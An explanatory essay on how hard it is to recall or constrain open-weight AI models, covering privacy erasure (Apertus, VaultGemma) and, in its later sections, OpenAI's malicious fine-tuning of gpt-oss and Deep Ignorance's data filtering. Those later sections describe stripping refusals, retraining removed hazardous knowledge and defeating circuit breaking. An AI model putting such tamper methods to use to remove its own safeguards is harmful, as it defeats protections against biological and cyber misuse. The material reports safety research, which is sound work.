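Meta had a much better chance of containing its first LLaMA models. When it announced them in February 2023, it offered the weights only to researchers it approved, under a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan.

The link was to a torrent, a way of sharing files in which people who download a file also send pieces of it to others. No central server holds the only copy, so a publisher cannot stop the sharing by contacting one host. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites, including one to GitHub about a program that fetched the leaked files. These requests could make the weights harder to find, but they did not remove copies from people's computers. In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to the public.

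Meta acted within weeks and knew whom it had approved, whereas Runway withdrew its model after it had been public for 22 months. Reacting quickly helps, but the leak shows that a publisher can do so and still lose control of its weights.

The woman could not use Meta's legal route, because she owns no copyright in a model. She could instead send Hugging Face a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. She would have to explain why the weights are illegal content, which depends on whether they contain her personal data.

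### When one company holds the copies

US orders to delete models have been more effective when the company had not released the model. In January 2021, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about its use of facial recognition and had broken its promise to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts.

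Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the facial data it had extracted from users' pictures without their consent. It also had to delete every facial recognition model and algorithm it had developed with users' photos or videos, and confirm this in a sworn statement. The FTC did not have to show that any model had memorised a face, because the order depended on how Everalbum had developed the models. This avoided the difficulty of testing for memorisation and the uncertainty of unlearning.

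The FTC has since used this remedy against other companies. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built with data it had unlawfully collected from children. In 2023, a settlement required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Directing third parties to delete data, like notifying recipients under the GDPR, depends on knowing who has the data.

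European authorities can also order a developer to delete a model. But if Everalbum had published its weights, other people could have kept using their copies even after the company deleted every file it held and truthfully swore that it had done so.

### Where control remains

Nobody in these cases removed a public model from circulation. Suppose 1,000 people hold a copy and each independently has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. On average, 10 copies would survive, and anyone holding one could upload the model again. The chance that all 1,000 would be deleted is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

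It is still possible to reduce how many people use a model, and several kinds of organisation can help:

| Who acts | What they can stop | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Original publisher | Downloads from its own page | Re-uploads and existing copies |
| Hosting platform | Downloads of copies it identifies | Disguised copies and other sites |
| App store | New installations of an app | The website and the weights |
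| Cloud provider | Use of the model on its servers | Use on customers' own computers |
| Company or public body using the model | Its own use | Everyone else's use |

Nobody on this list can reliably reach a torrent or a hard drive at home.

Hugging Face could have removed the community copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was openly labelled and had millions of downloads. A platform can easily recognise exact copies because their hashes match, but any change to the file produces a different hash. One of the archived files is Stable Diffusion 1.5 converted to a more compact number format, so a search for the original hash would miss it, and derivatives are even harder to find.

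Organisations that use a model may be easier to influence than its publisher. Begeek's *DeepSeek* (2026) reports that US civilian federal agencies must remove DeepSeek, but that private individuals are unaffected. An agency can check its own devices without help from China. In Europe, a data protection authority could similarly order a company to stop using a copy that contained unlawful personal data.

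The EU is also pressing distributors over "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of people. Its ban on them took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. The European Commission is already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their platforms, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect with fines up to €35M* (Stanciuc, 2026).

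### How much lower availability achieves

Civitai's removal of models of real people shows roughly what a large platform can do. These models are usually small adapters that make an image generator reproduce one person's appearance. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found 33,804 of them among 221,304 items on the site, about 15%. The adapters closely resemble a model that mimics someone's voice, which the EDPB gives as an example of a model that cannot be anonymous. The people they depict therefore have a clearer erasure claim than someone whose details a general model may have memorised by accident.

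In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on AI models of real people. It deleted at least 50,000, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Users had organised to save copies, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face under generic names. Searching for a person's name would not find these copies, so people needed a separate index to locate them.

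About a tenth of the deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face, where they were harder to find, so the deletions did reduce availability. But *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models with almost 15 million downloads, an average of roughly 430 each. Most people who wanted a particular model before the ban probably already had it. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) also notes that some models that broke the rules stayed accessible after removals.

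Evidence from deepfake websites is less encouraging. MrDeepfakes, a major site for sexual deepfakes, closed in 2025, about a week after the US Congress passed the Take It Down Act against non-consensual intimate images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three other sites for one year, and each had more posting in that year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. The closure may not have caused this growth, since the tools were also improving, but it didn't stop people from moving elsewhere.

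How much it helps to reduce availability depends on who is looking. A committed offender will search for an archived copy and needs only one. The woman's colleague typed her name into a chatbot that someone else had built, and probably would not have downloaded a model to find out about her health. If the firms behind popular chatbots replaced the weights or blocked the answer, most people who know her would never see the diagnosis. The old files would still contain it, so anyone determined enough to run a copy and ask about her could find it.

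## Apertus and VaultGemma: reducing personal data before release

A developer that keeps personal data out of the weights has less to withdraw later. Two open-weight models from September 2025 attempt this in different ways. Apertus, a public Swiss model from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, combines filtered training data with a training method that discourages the model from reproducing training text word for word. Google's VaultGemma uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much each piece of training text can affect the model.

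### What Apertus filters out

The Apertus team trained one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 70 billion, each on 15 trillion tokens of public text in more than 1,800 languages. It released the weights, the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. Anyone with enough storage could therefore rebuild the data and search it for the forum post about the woman with epilepsy, without asking the developer.

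*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the project's technical report, describes a filter that replaces email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with placeholders. The filter uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that recognise a string by its form. An email address has an @ sign and a domain, but the form of the word "epilepsy" doesn't show that it is a fact about someone. The filter would therefore leave the woman's name, home town and illness in the cousin's post. The team did not apply the filter to mathematics and code, where the patterns too often match things that aren't personal data.

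Apertus's training data also leaves out websites whose owners object to AI training. A site can use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers, or automated visitors, that it refuses. Many sites blocked AI crawlers only after their pages had been copied, and developers who respect these files usually apply the rules in force on the day of copying. The Apertus team instead collected robots.txt files in January 2025 and applied them to copies of the web going back to 2013. It checked the million English-language domains and the million other domains that had contributed the most text. If a site blocked any of the AI crawlers on the team's list, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team removed everything from that site. This removed about 8% of the tokens in the English data and 4% in the multilingual data.

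Whether this helps the woman depends on the forum's operator, who controls the opt-out. If the operator had blocked GPTBot, the team would have removed the whole forum, including the post, from the training data. If the forum had shut down before January 2025, the team would have found no robots.txt file and treated the text as usable, so the post could still be in the training data even though it was no longer on the web.

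The opt-out list is also getting old. Version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July 2026, uses data collected up to April 2026. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), a disclosure required by the EU's AI Act, the team reused the personal data filter and the January 2025 list. That list would not retroactively protect a forum that first blocked AI crawlers in June 2025.

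### Goldfish loss

In ordinary training, the model has to predict every token. Goldfish loss skips some of them, on average one in 50 in Apertus. The model still reads a skipped token as context for what follows, but the training software never corrects the model's guess at that token. The error for a stretch of text becomes:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × Σ *G*ᵢ × log *P*(*x*ᵢ given the earlier tokens)

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i*, *G*ᵢ is 0 if the software skips that token and 1 otherwise, and *n* is the number of tokens not skipped.

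When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess at each gap. A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model guesses correctly half the time, it gets all ten right in about 0.1% of attempts, and one wrong guess can make the rest of the text diverge from the original.

The gaps have to fall in the same places each time a passage appears. If the software chose them at random, a passage that appeared 128 times would have each of its tokens counted about 125 times, and the model could learn all of it. The Apertus training software therefore uses a hash of the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to skip each token, so repeated copies of a passage get the same gaps.

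To test the method, Hernández-Cano and colleagues planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books, in the training data between one and 128 times. They then gave the finished models up to 5,000 tokens of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models produced with the original. They used a score called Rouge-L, which measures the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, as a share of the original. Passages the 70-billion-parameter model had never seen scored about 0.178, because even unrelated texts share some common words, and passages it had seen 128 times scored 0.188. This is a strong result for a model the same size as the Llama 3.1 version that reproduced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book, although the two tests differ. In smaller trial models, Goldfish loss did not consistently reduce ability.

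The failures were the 22 of 10,672 planted passages that scored 0.7 or more. All came from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these texts with slightly different line breaks or spacing. A one-token difference changes the hash, so one copy fills in the gaps in another.

This protection is much weaker for short facts. The Swiss National AI Institute describes Goldfish loss as disabling word-for-word memorisation of sequences longer than 50 tokens, but the gaps come every 50 tokens only on average, and about 36% of 50-token stretches have none (0.98⁵⁰). If "epilepsy" is a single token, the software has a 2% chance of skipping it in the cousin's post, and otherwise the model learns it like any other word. If another site quoted the post, the gaps would fall elsewhere, because the post is probably short enough that most of it would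 follow different text.

The Gutenberg test cannot show whether Apertus has learned facts about private people, because it measures only the recall of long passages. The team planted material for a closer test, including invented personal details and documents about 100 fictional events, but the memorisation scores in its report come from the literary passages. The team also asked the chatbot version about private individuals by name, and it consistently refused to give information, but a refusal is weak evidence about what the weights contain. The team disabled the model's refusals before testing for weapons information, and doing the same for the test on private individuals would have made it more useful.

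### From a promised filter to promised updates

Hernández-Cano and colleagues are sceptical of fixing a model after training. They call output filtering a "symptomatic treatment" and note that unlearning requires a developer to know in advance which examples to remove. Yet the remedy for deletion requests in version 1.0 of Apertus was an output filter.

In the terms of use for version 1.0, the developers promised a regularly updated file of hash values reflecting the deletion requests they had received. They strongly advised users to download the file every six months and apply it to the model's output. Swiss AI's *Apertus-70B-2509*, the model's page on Hugging Face, repeats the advice and states that "currently no output filter is provided".

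Such a filter would probably have compared hashes of names or other strings in each answer with the hashes in the file. Hashing would avoid publishing a readable list of people who had asked for deletion. But anyone could hash the names in a phone book and look for matches, so the file might still reveal that the woman was on it. Exact matching would also miss a misspelling of her name or an answer that described her without naming her.

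Version 1.5 takes a different approach to deletion requests. Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, the page for the smaller model, again states that no output filter is available. The developers promise to try to handle deletion requests by updating the filters in their data pipeline and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and they strongly advise users to download the new weights every six months.

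New weights are a better remedy in principle, because a user cannot switch them off like a filter. How much they remove depends on how the developers make them. Version 1.5 is not a fresh start, since the team continued training version 1.0 on another 4 trillion tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger one:

*w*(version 1.5) = *w*(version 1.0) + Δ

If the forum post was in the data for version 1.0, deleting it from the pipeline would only have kept it out of Δ. The model's memory of the diagnosis might fade as training continued, as Meta argued about its own models, but nothing in that training would be designed to remove it. If later versions build on earlier ones in the same way, the woman's request will keep the post out of further training but won't erase what the model already learned from it. To remove that, the team would have to restart from an intermediate version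 saved before the model was trained on the post, and possibly repeat trillions of tokens of training.

The timetable is also slow. A request that arrives just after a release could wait six months for the next one, and a user who follows the advice could take another six months to install it. The first wait alone could exceed the GDPR's three-month limit, and Apertus has no filter to use in the meantime.

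### What the terms leave to each user

The terms for version 1.0, quoted in a thread titled *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, state that the model may contain or generate personal data and that each user processes this data "as independent controller". David Rosenthal, the lawyer who compared prompts to keys, was one of the project's advisers, and the clause fits his view that a model's legal status can differ between users.

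For a firm that builds a chatbot on Apertus, the clause mostly restates the law. But a contract cannot turn someone experimenting at home into a controller, and it does not release the Swiss developers from their own duties for training and publishing the model. Although the developers are outside the EU, they have formally placed version 1.5 on the EU market, so they would find it hard to argue that they do not offer it to people there.

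The woman has an address to write to and a chance of better weights later. She would still have to write to each firm that uses an old version, because the developers only advise updating. The old weights also remain available, and Hugging Face listed 528 downloads of the larger version 1.0 model in a month.

Two features of the terms may help her indirectly. Under the version 1.0 terms, users must cover any third-party claims against ETH Zurich and EPFL over their use of the model, which gives a firm a financial reason to update. Anyone who downloads version 1.5 from Hugging Face must share an email address and username, which gives the developers a list of people to notify.

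That list will have gaps. Apertus is available under the Apache 2.0 licence, and a participant in the Open Source Initiative thread pointed out that someone who accepted the version 1.0 terms could pass on an unmodified copy under that licence alone. The next recipient would not have to accept the terms or leave an email address.

### The guarantee behind VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a small language model with one billion parameters. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B, an earlier and much larger model (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025, *VaultGemma*). Google had already filtered certain personal information out of this data, but VaultGemma's main protection comes from the training itself.

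Differential privacy compares training on a dataset *D* with training on *D*′, which is the same dataset with one unit of data blanked out. Let *M* be the training procedure. For every set *S* of possible models:

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The inequality must also hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. It resembles the definition of approximate unlearning, but the developer satisfies it during training, before anyone asks for erasure. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee, and δ allows a very small chance of exceeding the limit.

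VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens. Suppose the forum post is in exactly one sequence, and a model trained without it would have a 0.1% chance of giving the woman's diagnosis in answer to her colleague's question, perhaps by guessing. Training on the post could raise that chance to at most 0.74%, because e² is about 7.4.

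Google achieved this by changing the training step. The software works out separately how each sequence would change the weights. If the size of that change exceeds a cap *C*, the software shrinks it to *C*. It then adds up the changes for the whole batch, adds random noise and divides by the batch size *B*:

step = (1/*B*) × (sum of capped changes + noise)

In VaultGemma, *B* was about 518,000 sequences, and the noise in each weight had a standard deviation of about 0.61 × *C*. The contributions from a grammatical pattern that appears in thousands of sequences add up to far more than the noise. One forum post, however unusual, can contribute at most *C*, and only in the few batches that include it.

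The most useful property of differential privacy for open weights is that nothing done to the model afterwards can weaken the guarantee for the original training data. A downloader can compress the weights, merge them, fine-tune them or run attacks not yet invented, and the 0.74% limit still holds unless they bring in other information about the woman. Output filters, refusals and approximate unlearning provide no such guarantee. The guarantee also covers every copy, so it does not depend on anyone installing an update. It does not cover new data, so a firm that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own patient files could still make the model memorise them.

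Sinha and colleagues warn that applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning leaves the much larger initial training set unprotected and can create "a false sense of security", especially with open weights, which attackers can examine directly.

### When one person appears in several sequences

The guarantee protects sequences, while the right to erasure belongs to people. If the woman's diagnosis is in *k* sequences, removing her from the data means blanking out all *k*, and the factor in the inequality grows from e^ε to e^(*k*ε). With the same starting chance of 0.1%, the limits are:

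| Sequences with her diagnosis | Factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 403 | 40% |
| 4 | 2,981 | Almost 100% |
| 7 | 1.2 million | Almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and the real effect of a few extra copies may be much smaller. But from the fourth sequence on, the guarantee is too weak to be useful to her.

A forum post could easily appear in four sequences if two replies quoted it and another site copied the thread. Even a post that was never quoted or copied could do so, because Google sampled its better sources more often. Sinha and colleagues report that the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although the number was below three for most sources. The guarantee treats each repeat as a separate unit.

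Google could have set a stricter limit of ε = 0.5 per sequence, which would keep ε at 2 for someone who appears in four sequences but would take more noise or larger batches. It could also have made the document the unit of privacy, so that repeats of the same post counted once. Making the person the unit would suit the GDPR best, but the developer would have to know which passages in 13 trillion tokens concern the same person, including those that use a nickname or only a first name.

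### Looking for memorised text

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

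Finding no memorised sequences in a million samples is still consistent with a memorisation rate of up to about three in a million. The training data would fill roughly 13 billion sequences, so almost 40,000 of them could be memorised.

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, tests VaultGemma on passages where memorisation was most likely. The roughly 15,000 passages each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, and have only one continuation there. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for a Llama model of about VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

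Google has not published VaultGemma's training data, so we can't be certain that it included these passages, and the model may have produced some of the more predictable ones without having memorised them. But in one case it produced the second half of a cryptographic hash, which can't be predicted from the first half. The result is compatible with the guarantee, because five copies of a passage raise the factor to about 22,000. Differential privacy reduced memorisation of frequently repeated text by about 30%, less than the tests on random samples suggest.

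The same researchers tried to extract personal details from the model with simple prompts, such as a request for the email address of someone with a common first name. They report that two of 200 answers contained details of real people, which they confirmed through web searches. This evidence is weaker because the 200 queries included at most 60 different ones, made from six prompt templates and ten names, and the model was set to always give the same answer to the same prompt. The model might also have combined a common name with a standard work address without having seen the two together. Diwan and colleagues accept that they cannot show the details came from the training data.

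### The loss of ability

Noise and capped changes make it harder for a model to learn, especially about things that few documents mention. Sinha and colleagues compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
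| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma's reported performance is about five years behind that of ordinary models. Part of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training recipe. But differential privacy would be expected to cause the large drop in factual recall, because the software treats an obscure historical date the same as a private diagnosis if each appears in only one document.

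A model that knows less may also invent more false claims. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured FactScore, the share of individual claims in an answer that a reference source supports. VaultGemma scored 39.5% on science topics and 43.2% on AI topics, compared with 50.4% and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. If the woman's colleague asked VaultGemma about her health, it would be less likely to reveal her epilepsy but might well invent another illness. That would raise the same accuracy problem as unlearning with false replacement answers, though it would not be a leak from the training data.

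VaultGemma is also tiny by current standards. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 times as many parameters. Google Research's announcement, *VaultGemma*, described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy at that time. Sinha and colleagues published formulas for predicting how larger models trained this way would perform, and their prediction of VaultGemma's training error was within 1% of the actual figure. Developers can use these formulas to plan a larger model, but the formulas don't show that it could match ordinary models at an acceptable cost.

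### Would either model count as anonymous?

Apertus probably would not pass the EDPB's test. Its developers have shown that it rarely recites long passages, but the test concerns any personal data that someone could obtain, and a name with a diagnosis takes only a few tokens. The filter removes neither names nor diagnoses, and the terms for version 1.0 warn that the model may contain personal data. The developers' openness would still help a firm that had to explain its use of the model to an authority, because the firm could inspect the training data and methods instead of relying on assurances.

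VaultGemma comes closer. Google DeepMind advertises on the product page, *VaultGemma*, that the model "helps ensure privacy compliance", which is reasonable if "helps" is taken literally. For a private person whose details are in only one sequence, Google can point to a proof, which no test on a sample could replace. For someone whose details are in four or more, it has to rely on ordinary tests, and the results of Diwan and colleagues make those tests harder to rely on.

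Public figures pose a different problem. A president's name is also personal data, and it appears in so many documents that a model trained with differential privacy still learns it. If "any data subject" includes politicians and film stars, a model that can answer basic questions about them fails the EDPB's test, however well it protects everyone else. Almost no useful general-purpose model could then be anonymous. An authority might therefore do better to treat VaultGemma's training method as a safeguard when it weighs Google's legitimate interest against the interests of people like the woman.

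## gpt-oss and Deep Ignorance: dangerous capabilities in open weights

Some developers worry that their weights could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Like a developer who receives a deletion request, they cannot correct every copy after release. In August 2025, two teams published ways to address this before release. OpenAI tried to find out how harmful a skilled attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to train a model that never learned the hazardous material.

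### Building the attacker's version

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticize developers of earlier open models for mostly reporting how often the released version refused. The OpenAI team instead fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, a method it calls malicious fine-tuning.

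The imagined attacker has technical skill, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch. The team first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The team then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. It described its methods only in outline and did not release the modified weights.

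Refusals can give a misleading picture of a model's capabilities. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the biology version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The framework's "High" level covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions for the release: whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could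 do in biology. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High.

### How gpt-oss compared

OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that it had rated below High. In OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, helped run four more tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average. The paper's summary, that gpt-oss underperformed o3, therefore suggests a wider gap than the tests found. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had also begun treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer hosted system, as High in biology, so o3 may have been close to the threshold.

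Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The exception was a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, where gpt-oss did clearly better than the rest. Only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get out of the other three. It therefore overstates how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, which is a safer error than understating it.

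The cybersecurity version was barely better than the original. The team trained and tested it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver finds a hidden string by breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. No version of gpt-oss scored above o3. In simulated computer networks, all the models failed every task unless they received hints. Most of the failures came from misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

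In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, not with other open models. Some later figures from CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, the US standards institute, help to fill this gap. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real web applications, and Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag exercises:

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |
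| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |

DeepSeek R1-0528 was already available when OpenAI released gpt-oss, which scored 14 points higher on Cybench. So gpt-oss may have advanced open models more in cybersecurity than in biology, although the table leaves out the original Kimi K2 and Qwen3. OpenAI did not pursue this because every model it had evaluated was well below High in cybersecurity.

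### What the tests could miss

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they might have underestimated an attacker. Their training data was fairly small and included no previously unknown software flaws. They ran the model with simple supporting software, although earlier research had found that splitting a task among several cooperating copies can improve results. An attacker might also train the model on hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Some scores had error margins of several percentage points. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps that an attacker would find difficult, so they measured danger only indirectly.

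The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them at least once. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer can make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live network probably can't, because the failed attempts would expose the attack.

An assessment of open weights also has to hold for as long as people keep copies. If better software for running AI agents appears in 2027, people can use it with the gpt-oss weights they downloaded in 2025.

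The second release question has a different problem, because it measures danger relative to other open models. If each new open model may score up to four points above the best existing one on some test of dangerous ability, ten releases could raise the best score by 40 points without any developer taking a large step. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, likewise calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier "important but not sufficient".

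### Filtering out hazardous biology

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned. It filtered out some hazardous text and used only about half of several biology datasets, which still left the model plenty of biology to learn from. The reduction had little visible effect. On biology tests, gpt-oss performed about as well as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced this way.

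O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more aggressively. Their full pipeline has two stages, starting with a keyword search for terms that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier, trained on examples labelled by experts and by a language model, then estimates how likely each of the other documents is to contain hazardous material.

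The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword search flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, and the whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 graphics processors.

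Deep Ignorance trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 550 billion tokens, about a twenty-seventh of the text used for the first version of Apertus. The paper measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of facts that are related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for guessing. The paper therefore removed items that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version that scored each answer separately. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

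Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' other abilities, including their knowledge of school and college biology. But Deep Ignorance left virology and medical genomics out of its measure of harmless biology because they overlap too much with the hazardous topics. The result therefore doesn't show how filtering affects the people most likely to need the deleted text, such as vaccine researchers. A company that hosts its model could give vetted scientists access to a separate database of the missing material, but the publisher of an open model cannot choose its users this way.

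### Training the knowledge back in

The team then tried to undo its own safeguard by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous documents. Each training step used 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens:

16 × 2,048 ≈ 33,000 tokens per step

305 million tokens ÷ 33,000 ≈ 9,300 steps

The filtered models still resisted after this training, which the paper rounds to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

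This is a large improvement, though O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run many thousands. The researchers expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. WMDP's documents and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are only stand-ins for dangerous material, which would take rarer expertise to assemble. That might stop an individual or a small group, but probably not a government weapons programme.

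The team also added false information about hazardous biology to the training data, hoping to make the correct facts harder to learn later. This added little protection. Training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because exposure to the subject helped them guess.

### When the user supplies the material

Filtering the training data keeps knowledge out of a model's weights, but the model can still use that knowledge if it is supplied in the prompt. For each of 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, O'Brien and colleagues gave the models the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Someone who downloads a filtered model can connect it to a search engine or a folder of papers, and the developer cannot prevent this.

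O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the material with a search tool could also read it, so the model may add little. That is a fair point about looking up facts, but it is less reassuring for much stronger models, which might explain a paper to a novice, combine it with others or work out why an experiment failed. The experiment does not show how much these abilities would help, because it used small models and questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the summary.

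### Removing hazardous knowledge after training

A developer that has already trained its model would have to retrain it from scratch to filter its training data. It could instead try unlearning, for example with RMU. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that earlier tests had found to be among the most resistant to tampering.

Suppose *h* is the list of activations that a hazardous passage produces in the original model, and *h*′ the list it produces after circuit breaking. The method trains a small set of extra weights so that

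*h* · *h*′ ≈ 0

In other words, the new activations point in a direction unrelated to the old ones, so the rest of the model can make little use of them. On harmless text, the training keeps *h*′ close to *h*. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. The differences appeared when someone changed the model or supplied the answer:

| | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
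|---|---|---|
| When the developer applies it | Before training | After training |
| Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text | No return of hazardous knowledge | Protection quickly fails |
| Further training on hazardous text | Much more resistant | Less resistant |
| Answer included in the prompt | Model uses it | Model struggles to use it |
| Hazardous training and answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

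The second row matters most for ordinary users, because a firm could adapt a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally restore hazardous knowledge, much as compression can restore an unlearned diagnosis. One explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues take from earlier research, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the network, and a little more training removes it. Filtering the training data leaves much less hazardous knowledge in the model for further training to restore.

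The two methods have different weaknesses, so combining them protected better against several attacks than either did alone. But the combination also failed when the team fine-tuned the models on hazardous text and then put the answer in the prompt, and an attacker who has downloaded the weights can easily do both.

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025), published seven months before *Deep Ignorance*, argued that unlearning could not fully solve this problem. Knowledge about viruses is useful for both vaccines and weapons, so removing it harms legitimate work. A model may also combine facts that look harmless separately into something dangerous. Both objections apply to filtering too. Filtering improves on unlearning mainly in durability, and does not help a developer decide which knowledge is too dangerous to include.

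### Why coding is harder to filter

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. A model is unlikely to work out the details of an obscure laboratory technique from novels, recipes and football reports, so removing the few documents that describe the technique keeps the model from learning it, with little effect on what else the model knows.

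Deep Ignorance contrasts this with general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Other researchers had found that filtering toxic material from training data sometimes made models easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. A model can be abusive without knowing any rare facts, and some exposure to abuse may help it learn what to avoid.

Hacking is a third case, because it depends heavily on ordinary programming skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, notice a mistake, write a program and debug it, as good software engineers do every day. A developer could delete every text about computer security from the training data and still produce a model that can hack well, because the model would learn most of the necessary skills from the remaining code.

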